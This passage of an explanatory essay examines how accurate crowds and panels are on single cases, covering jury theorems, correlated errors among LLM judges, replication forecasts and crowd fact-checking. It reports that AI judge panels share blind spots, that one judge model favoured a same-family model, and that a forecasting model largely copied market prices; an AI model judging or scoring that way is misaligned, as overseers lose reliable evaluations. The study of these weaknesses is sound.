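| Raters per case | Ordinary cases | Misleading cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| 101 or more | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

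In 1,000 cases, replacing one rater with a majority of eleven corrects about 177 of the ordinary cases and spoils about 44 of the misleading ones, so the developer gains about 133 correct verdicts overall. But of the 200 misleading cases, a single rater gets 60 right, a majority of eleven gets only about 16, and a huge crowd gets none.

The developer also can't tell from the votes which cases are misleading. About 70% of a large crowd votes for the right answer on an ordinary case and for the wrong answer on a misleading one, so the developer sees a 70–30 split either way. Even when eleven raters all agree, they are right only 80% of the time, because unanimous errors on misleading cases are a quarter as common as unanimous correct verdicts on ordinary ones. Someone who knew only that each rater is right 62% of the time, and assumed the raters were independent, would expect a unanimous verdict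 to be right 99.5% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's chapter discusses an argument that people cannot remain worse than chance for long, because once they notice, they can reverse their judgments. Reversing works for someone who is usually wrong about a recognizable kind of question. In the example, raters who reversed every judgment would be right only 38% of the time. They would have to reverse only their judgments on the misleading cases, and they can't tell from the votes which cases those are.

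#### How a majority vote can spoil a correct aggregate

The raters in the earlier example reported the correct error rate of 10% by flagging 30% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones. Suppose eleven raters check every answer independently, each with these same chances of flagging it, and the developer counts an answer as wrong only if at least six of them flag it.

The majority now flags about 8 of the 100 wrong answers and almost none of the 900 right ones. Accuracy on single answers rises from 86% to about 91%, but the reported error rate falls from 10% to under 1%. With a very large crowd, the majority would flag nothing. To estimate the error rate, the developer should count individual flags, which are still 10% of all ratings, rather than majority verdicts.

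#### When a larger group does worse

The tendency to competence excludes some voters who are right on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with the two kinds equally common. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, a majority vote of 101 about 71%, and a majority vote of 10,001 about 51%. Accuracy falls because larger majorities become almost certain to be wrong on difficult problems, while their accuracy on easy ones has almost no room to improve.

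All three theorems also assume that the voters are equally competent. If they aren't, adding voters can make the majority less accurate. If a developer has one rater who is right 90% of the time and adds two who are right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

Under the original theorem, a developer could compensate for poor raters by hiring more of them. Under the Competence-Sensitive theorem, the ceiling on accuracy rises only if fewer cases are misleading, for instance because raters get better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts people who interpret one fixed body of evidence with doctors who each run a new test on the same patient. Each new doctor adds information as well as an opinion, but something about the patient could still make all the tests unreliable.

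### How many votes is a crowd worth?

Statisticians summarize the cost of correlated errors with an *effective number of votes*. Suppose each of *k* votes has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *φ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the raters always err on the same items. The mean of the votes then has variance (*σ*²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). The mean of *m* independent votes has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

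effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

As the number of raters *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/*φ*. In the worked example, the correlation *φ* is about 0.11, so eleven raters are equivalent to 5.3 independent votes, and a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most about nine. The correlation comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of case.

The effective number measures how precisely we know a panel's average vote, not how often the majority is right. For Dietrich and Spiekermann's voters with 99% and 49% competence, *φ* is about 0.32, so a huge crowd has an effective number of about three. A majority of three independent voters, each right 74% of the time, would be right 83% of the time, but the actual crowd's accuracy falls to 50%.

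### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Some of the best measurements of correlated errors come from panels of LLM judges, because a researcher can have the same judges rate every item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

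The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96. By the formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. To estimate how often a majority of independent judges would have been right, Kohli simulated votes with each judge's usual pattern of mistakes, drawn separately for items of low, medium and high difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. Difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the 22-point gap.

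94% is not a realistic target for these nine models. An item can be clear to people and still mislead language models, and sorting items by human disagreement won't reveal that. If Kohli could have held every shared influence fixed, the votes might have looked independent, with the models less than 50% likely to be right on some items. The gap therefore measures the models' shared blind spots, and a better way of counting their votes could not close it.

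#### What a unanimous verdict is worth

If judges err independently and are equally accurate, the chance that their majority is right depends only on its margin. When each judge is right with probability *p*, and either verdict is equally likely to be correct before the vote, a majority ahead by *d* votes is right with odds of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*d* to 1. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before the vote, but an 84.5% chance once the vote has split 8–6.

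Excellent panels also split often. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent in 61% of cases. Dissent alone is therefore no reason to think a panel has failed. Unanimity can be more misleading, because a panel that is all wrong looks the same as one that is all right, and correlated errors make all-wrong panels more common.

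In Kohli's study, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Their accuracy on the other items was only 63.1%, so agreement was a sign of accuracy. But they were still wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items, while independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not all choose the same label.

#### Can a better way of counting help?

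Kohli also compared the panel with its most accurate member on this task and three others. RewardBench, the last row, consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

| Task | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
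| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, since a developer can identify the best judge only by checking the judges against correct answers. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the items in the first row, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge chosen at random would be on average. That is still a much smaller gain than one would expect from nine opinions.

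Changing how the votes were combined made little difference. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error rates with the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made results on AlphaNLI worse. But when the aim was to rank texts, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that weighting judges by their inferred reliability beat plain averaging.

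Changing the prompt did not make the judges independent either. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of judges at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

#### Are human raters more independent?

Kohli reports that human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the LLM judges. But this comparison can't measure how often people make the same mistakes about the truth. The calculation drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 and treated annotators as interchangeable, rather than tracking each person across items.

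The slight difference in panel size hardly matters, since nine human raters would be worth between 3.9 and 5.5 votes by the same formula. The larger problem is that the correct answer was defined as the most common label among those same 100 people. If a sentence misled most of them, their mistake became the correct answer, and anyone who avoided it was counted as wrong. No item could therefore be a misleading case for this crowd, and the method can't detect errors that most people share.

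This standard also affects the figures for the LLM judges. Of the 51 items on which all nine judges were wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average about 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the correlation doesn't depend only on such items. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers didn't come from a poll of annotators, they were worth 2.0.

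### Better models share more of their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of over 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

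Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more errors. They studied 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They warn that shared errors could weaken panels of LLM judges as people rely on them more.

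Shared errors can also distort an aggregate. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. This overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underestimated the accuracy of better models, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had missed.

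Goel and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of favoritism reversed a ranking. They had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers to thousands of difficult questions, and it marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

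These 2025 studies used models that are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Ten smaller open-weight judges averaged only 63% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.18, and together they were worth 3.75 independent votes.

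That is not a good reason to choose the second panel, because its majority was right on only 60% of the pairs, compared with 93% for the three stronger judges. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy was 91.5%, slightly below that of the three strong judges alone. In another experiment, they altered the reference answers so that a subgroup of judges failed together. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority became less reliable. A developer therefore has to check a panel's accuracy directly, using items with known answers.

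The effective number is more useful for judging how certain a comparison between systems is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers and compared two statistical tests. One treated the 1,000 votes as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, and the other treated the ten votes on each pair as a single piece. In up to 28% of such comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference between the systems.

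Quite different kinds of automated judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", another type of system for scoring texts. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The causes are uncertain but may include similar training and an overly literal reading of the scoring rules.

### When agreement is good evidence

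Panels do much better on questions that people can get wrong in many different ways. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different companies each solved a problem without seeing the others' work. Liu then used their most common answer to choose among twelve candidate solutions that one of the models had produced. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer among the twelve candidates. No way of choosing among the twelve could have done better, because none of them was correct on the other problems.

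Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all lead to the same answer, while different mistakes usually lead to different answers. The right answer can therefore win a vote even if most voters are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by List and Goodin (2001) for votes with more than two options, which requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If 40% of votes are right and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer wins because each wrong answer gets only 10%.

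The advantage disappears when the wrong answers coincide. Liu calls the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", since no measure of agreement can detect such an error. For *M* models it is

floor = *s*^*M* × E[(1 − *p*)^*M*]

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E is the average over problems, and *s* is the chance that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it errs. The measured floor was zero on the 2024 competition problems, 3% on a set of graduate science questions and 14% on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. On the science questions, the panel raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%, although the candidates included a correct answer 53% of the time.

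*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even clearer failure of majority voting on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which one.

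Raters of AI answers usually face the least favorable format, in which they approve or reject an answer or choose the better of two. Only one option is wrong, so all mistaken votes go to it and *s* is 1. If raters instead wrote down what is wrong with an answer, their mistakes could differ more, though several raters could still misunderstand the answer in the same way.

### What if there is no correct answer?

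Every jury theorem assumes that one option is correct regardless of what the group decides. Critics object that many votes, especially in politics, concern values or preferences, so there is no truth for the majority to find. The same objection applies when raters choose the friendlier of two replies.

Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that the theorems require only some fact that is independent of the vote. That fact can be logical rather than physical, as when logicians vote on whether an argument is valid. It can also be a moral or social standard, if the standard exists before the group decides. They concede that some judgments, perhaps including those of taste, may have no correct answer.

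They also argue that the real problem is often an ambiguous question. A voter in a presidential election may be choosing the candidate who would best serve the public or the one most citizens would prefer, and these may be different people. "Which reply is better?" is ambiguous in a similar way, since one rater may choose the more accurate reply and another the one most users would like. If the developer asks which reply most users would prefer, a representative sample of users can reveal the answer by voting for their own favorites. But most users may prefer a false reply, so that vote can't also settle which reply is more accurate. Some disagreement among raters is legitimate even when the question is clear.

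Even if a correct answer exists, the available evidence may not be enough to determine it. A court can weigh all the evidence properly and still convict an innocent person because the evidence is misleading. Similarly, raters who see only an AI model's summary of a document may be unable to tell whether it leaves out something important. Adding more raters would not fix this, because they would see only the same summary.

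## How well do crowds forecast individual outcomes?

People who rate an AI model's answers may disagree about what counts as correct, but a forecast can be checked against what happened. One set of forecasts also gives both an expected overall rate and a prediction for each item, so researchers can directly compare accuracy on the total with accuracy on single cases.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

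Suppose half of a set of published studies would hold up if other scientists repeated them. A forecaster who gives every study a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has the overall rate exactly right. But this forecaster scores 0.25 and can't tell anyone which studies will fail. The nonprofit Center for Open Science, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, uses 0.25 as the score of someone with no information, and divides the Brier score into three parts:

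Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of events that happened. It is largest when *r* is one half, and forecasters can't change it. To find the other two parts, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of that group that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. It measures discrimination, and it is zero if studies with an 80% forecast replicate just as often as studies with a 20% forecast.

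In the table, three forecasters predict the results of 100 studies, 50 of which replicate. Forecasters B and C sort the studies into the same two groups of 50. Forty studies replicate in the better group and 10 in the worse group.

| Forecaster | Expected rate | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% for every study | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B: 80% for one group, 20% for the other | 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
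| C: 95% for one group, 35% for the other | 65% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

C overestimates the overall rate by 15 points and still scores much better than A, who has it exactly right.

The AUC in the last column is the chance that a study that replicated had a higher forecast than one that failed, with ties counted as half. For B, the study that replicated has the higher forecast in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the two tie in another 32%, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. C has the same AUC because adding 15 points to every forecast leaves their order unchanged.

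### Predicting which studies will replicate

Forecasts of scientific replication are the best test of the gap between average and individual accuracy, because researchers eventually learn both the overall replication rate and the result for each study. A replication repeats a study with new data, and most projects count it as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Forecasters answer surveys or trade in prediction markets before the results are known. A market contract pays one token if the study replicates and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.7 implies roughly a 70% chance of replication.

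The largest such project, SCORE, was funded by the US defense research agency DARPA and published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated. Two teams had collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, had groups read a paper, make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them privately.

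In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues found that both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. Given one study that replicated and one that failed to, the forecasts ranked the one that replicated higher about three times in four.

Crowd forecasts still get many individual studies wrong. Suppose half of all studies replicate, and the forecasts for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.76 then puts the centers of the curves one standard deviation apart, and even the best cutoff sorts only 69% of studies correctly. Measured accuracy was close to this, with a median of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

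The Center for Open Science's announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives higher figures of 76% and 78%, which come from each method's "best performing metric". They match the tops of the ranges in Mody and colleagues' results, 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and 59% to 78% for repliCATS. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes 38 ways of combining the group's estimates. Choosing the best of many methods after seeing the outcomes inflates the measured accuracy, so the medians are a better guide to how the next set of forecasts would do.

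Reports also differ on how many replications were in this test. Mody and colleagues give 37, while The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. The figure of 37 is safer to use with these accuracy figures because the researchers report them together. The figure of 132 may refer to a wider comparison within SCORE. An accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction with 37 studies, and about 8 points with 132.

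Another SCORE analysis, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* by Abatayo and colleagues, found a weaker relationship. It compared replication results with a range of human and machine predictions, and the correlations ran from −.10 to .47, with a median of .23. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about .45, so the two human methods look better than most of the predictions in that comparison.

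Some apparent mistakes may also come from how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the criterion. A forecaster could correctly judge that an effect is real but small and still lose the bet because the replication was not statistically significant.

### Getting the rate right and getting the cases right

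In some replication projects, crowds forecast the overall replication rate accurately but individual results poorly, while other projects show the opposite. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four projects. The table adds two later studies. A forecast counts as correct if the final market price was on the right side of 50%, and the "one guess" column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common result.

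| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market forecast | Correct | One guess | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 62% | .84 |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 54% | .76 |
| Psychology, 2008 journals | 40 | 37.5% | 56% | 70% | 62.5% | .42 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | .30 |
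| Classic psychology experiments | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 57% | .43 |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 65% | .41 |

For the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, the prediction market was right about both the overall replication rate and most of the individual results. In Many Labs 2, the market overestimated the rate by 18 percentage points but distinguished well between studies that replicated and studies that didn't, the reverse of the expected pattern. The economics market overestimated the rate by 14 percentage points and did no better on individual studies than always predicting success. Only the COVID-19 market fit the expected pattern of an accurate overall rate and weak individual forecasts.

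These results suggest that a crowd's accuracy on the overall rate is largely separate from its accuracy on individual cases. A correct overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the crowd's individual judgments are good, and those judgments can still be useful when the rate is wrong.

Forecasters were usually too optimistic. Across the four pooled projects, the average market price was 63%, while 49% of findings replicated. Forecasters correctly expected the lowest replication rate, on average, for the psychology findings from 2008, but they expected the highest for economics, when the COVID-19 preprints actually had the highest. Different people traded in each project, so this is only a rough test of whether crowds can forecast differences between fields.

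The quality of the replications may explain some of the variation. Many Labs 2 and the *Science* and *Nature* project had the strongest correlations between forecasts and outcomes. They also used especially large samples, so a real effect was less likely to fail to replicate by chance.

#### A crowd that missed both

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) examined replications of well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. Of the 28 studies, 16 (57%) replicated. The markets predicted that 70% would, and a survey of the same people predicted 65%. Market prices correlated with outcomes at .43, and average survey answers at .26. Each method was right about 18 studies, two more than someone would get by predicting success every time.

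The markets' Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. A forecaster who gave every study a 57% chance of replicating, which was the overall replication rate, would have scored 0.245. More than a hundred completed surveys were therefore barely more useful for judging single studies than the overall rate.

Correcting the optimism would not have helped much. An average overestimate of 13 points adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the Brier score. If the organizers had subtracted 13 points from every price, the markets' score would have improved from 0.22 to about 0.20. The rest of the error came from not knowing which studies would fail.

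With only 28 studies, though, the true correlation for the markets could plausibly be anywhere from .07 to .69. The observed correlation was .08 for the 12 studies in the first round and .56 for the 16 in the second. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap between the predicted and actual rates.

#### A crowd with an almost perfect total

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of an accurate total with poor individual forecasts. Preprints are papers that scientists post before peer review. Using the repliCATS method, 98 people with experience of judging research and 88 undergraduates forecast whether 100 claims would replicate. Adequate replications were later available for 29 of those claims.

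After discussion, the experienced groups predicted that 64.8% of the claims would replicate, and 65.4% did. But their forecasts had a correlation of .25 with the outcomes, too weak to rule out chance. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 64% of cases, no better than predicting success for every claim. The undergraduates expected 69.1% to replicate and were right in 66% of cases, with a correlation of .18 between their forecasts and the outcomes.

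The crowd's near-perfect forecast of the total was partly luck. With 29 studies, chance alone moves the replication rate by about 9 points, so even a crowd that knew the long-run rate exactly would usually miss the observed rate by several points.

Discussion had no consistent effect on accuracy. It raised the share of correct forecasts from 59% to 66% in the undergraduate groups and lowered it from 69% to 64% in the experienced groups. Scores on a quiz about statistics and replication did not reliably predict accuracy.

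The experienced groups were right more often when the replication team collected new data (72%) than when it used existing data from another source (54%). The existing data may not have matched the original question as closely, so some forecasts may have been reasonable answers to a slightly different question. Attitudes and behavior were also changing quickly during the pandemic, so people who had judged a claim well for the spring of 2020 could be wrong about it a year later.

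#### What the crowd adds to a simple rule

Much of a crowd's skill at judging which studies will replicate may come from the *p*-value in the original paper. The *p*-value indicates how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect, so a lower value is usually stronger evidence. In Gordon and colleagues' pooled data, 74% of findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one.

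Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time. The markets were right 73% of the time, so this simple rule would have done about as well for yes-or-no predictions. But the market prices carried some extra information, since they correlated with outcomes at .58, compared with .46 for the two *p*-value groups.

For the COVID-19 preprints, the market organizers used the original *p*-values to set the starting prices. Those prices were on the right side of 50% for 22 of the 29 studies. After trading, the final prices were on the right side for 20. The difference is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it made them better.

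More trading also brings diminishing returns. In the pooled markets, 65% of the total reduction in error came within the first hour, and 90% within the first 69 trades. After that, the error fluctuated without steady improvement. We would expect this if the traders all read the same papers and soon ran out of new information. Correlated errors limit majority votes in the same way.

#### When to trust a single forecast

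In the pooled markets, forecasts that a finding would fail to replicate were much more reliable than forecasts that it would succeed. The markets predicted that 31 findings would fail, and only three of those replicated. But about a third of the findings they predicted would succeed failed to replicate.

The crowd's optimism probably explains part of this difference. Prices are typically 14 points too high, so a price just below 50% implies about a 35% chance of replication. The crowd therefore predicts failure only when it sees strong reasons for doubt. Gordon and colleagues add that some of the failed replications may have missed real effects. Either way, a funder could reasonably treat a low price as a warning about a particular study, though a high price would be much less reassuring.

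Crowds can also do worse than chance. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey in which experts predicted whether five mouse experiments in cancer research would replicate. None of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and the experts were right only 30% of the time. When every outcome is the same, a crowd that is too optimistic about the total must also be wrong about most cases.

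### Do machines do better?

SCORE also set out to replace human forecasters with software. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts. The systems learned to predict experts' judgments from features of a paper and its text. Their scores were distributed somewhat like the experts' scores but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. So a machine can roughly match the overall pattern of human ratings without being useful on single items.

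The Center for Open Science then ran an open competition over three rounds. The last column of the table shows the difference in replication rate between the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts and the fifth with the lowest.

| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
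| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, the forecasts varied but were almost unrelated to the outcomes. That is worse than giving every claim a 50% chance, because confident forecasts without information add calibration error without improving resolution. The organizers then released the outcomes for the teams to learn from. In the second round, 78% of the claims ranked in the top fifth by forecast replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

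The third round also reversed the expected pattern. The systems still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but nearly half the teams scored worse than 0.25. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had adjusted their forecasts to the earlier rounds, in which more than half of the claims replicated. The new claims came from a different project, on health behavior, and fewer of them replicated. With only 41 claims, chance may also have affected the scores.

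These results use each team's best-scoring set of predictions, so they somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy. The organizers want Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats such forecasts as a workable way to assess research. The averages and correlations reported by Gordon and colleagues imply a score of about 0.19 for the human markets. The people and the machines judged different claims, so the comparison is only approximate.

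People and software can also trade in the same market. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained software traders on 402 earlier replications and tested them on 30 new ones. According to a review on PREReview, the market with only software traders predicted that all 30 would replicate, with every price between about 0.62 and 0.76. Its prices, much like forecaster A's forecasts in the first table, barely distinguished one study from another.

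Results with human traders were as good as or better than those without them in most fields, but worse in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so a single result could change the comparison.

### Forecasting politics and social change

AI systems have done much better at predicting events in the news. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. One AI system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, many of which are about one-off events.

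*The Copier Line*, an essay about that report, describes two objections from the forecasting company Good Judgment. First, the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024, while the AI models had continued to improve. Second, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown in the test.

The second objection matters most for judging single cases. A model that copies a good market price will be as accurate as the market, which may be enough for someone who only needs a forecast. But the copy adds no information, and its accuracy doesn't show how well the model would do on questions where no human crowd had already set a price. A fair test would withhold the prices, or check whether the model's forecast and the price together are more accurate than the price alone.

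Human crowds can also do badly on trends. In 2023 Grossmann and colleagues reported on two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly changes in measures like life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams had data on past trends, yet on average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming the latest value would continue. They also did not beat the average forecast of members of the public.

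For forecasters, a future trend is a single case, so this does not contradict the idea that crowds are good at trends. When raters estimate an error rate from 1,000 answers, they make 1,000 judgments, and their opposite mistakes can cancel out. Next year's level of political polarization is also an aggregate, but each forecaster makes only one judgment about it. If an unexpected event changes that level, nearly everyone will be wrong in the same direction.

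## Can crowds tell whether a particular news story is true?

Deciding whether a news story is true is nearly the same task as deciding whether an AI model's answer is factually accurate. In both cases, a rater who usually has no special knowledge of the subject reads a short text and judges whether its claims are true. Social media companies became interested in using crowds to check news because professional fact-checkers can't keep up with everything users post.

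### Publishers and single articles

Crowds do well at rating whole publishers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which laypeople's trust in news outlets correlated very highly with professional fact-checkers' ratings. But an outlet's reliability summarizes everything it publishes. Suppose 30 of every 100 articles on one website are false, compared with 5 of every 100 on another. A crowd that trusts the second site more has ranked the two correctly. But a platform that used this ranking to label everything on the first site as false would mislabel 70 true articles for every 30 false ones it caught, and would miss all the false articles on the second site.

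Publisher ratings also penalize new or specialized outlets that report accurately, because people overwhelmingly distrust outlets they haven't heard of. For these reasons, Allen and colleagues tested crowds on single articles, which they expected to be much harder to judge.

### Two studies with opposite results

Facebook gave Allen and colleagues 796 articles that its software had selected because they seemed likely to be false, were spreading widely, or dealt with civic or health topics. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then picked 207 of the rest at random. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Half the raters also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

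The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at .62 on average. When raters knew the publisher, the average rating of eight laypeople, balanced between the political parties, correlated at .58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation reached .66. A crowd of 26 separated true articles from the rest with an AUC of 0.86. Individual raters still misjudged many headlines. The researchers estimated that a useful crowd of ten would cost about 90 cents per article.

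Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached the opposite conclusion. They chose 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites and collected 12,883 evaluations within 72 hours of publication. They formed crowds of one to 25 people and compared them with a panel of six professional fact-checkers, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University center behind the study.

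Godel's team later set the two designs side by side in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 that Facebook's software had flagged, from mainstream and low-quality sites | 135 popular ones from low-quality sites |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Up to 72 hours |
| What lay raters saw | Headline and lede | Full article |
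| Measure of success | Correlation with fact-checkers' average rating | Match with fact-checkers' most common verdict |
| Crowd's result | .66 with 22 raters | Below 63% |
| One fact-checker's result | .62 | 72.8% |

Godel and colleagues also tried crowds only of people with high political knowledge, and their most common answer was right 64% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

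### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies kept score. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to match. If *m* fact-checkers have an average correlation of *r* with each other, and their ratings vary equally, then

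correlation with one fact-checker = correlation with their average × √((1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*)

With three fact-checkers and *r* = .62, the multiplier is 0.86, so the crowd's .66 becomes about .57, lower than a fact-checker's .62. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, noticed the mismatch and found the fair comparison in an appendix to Allen's study, where the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker.

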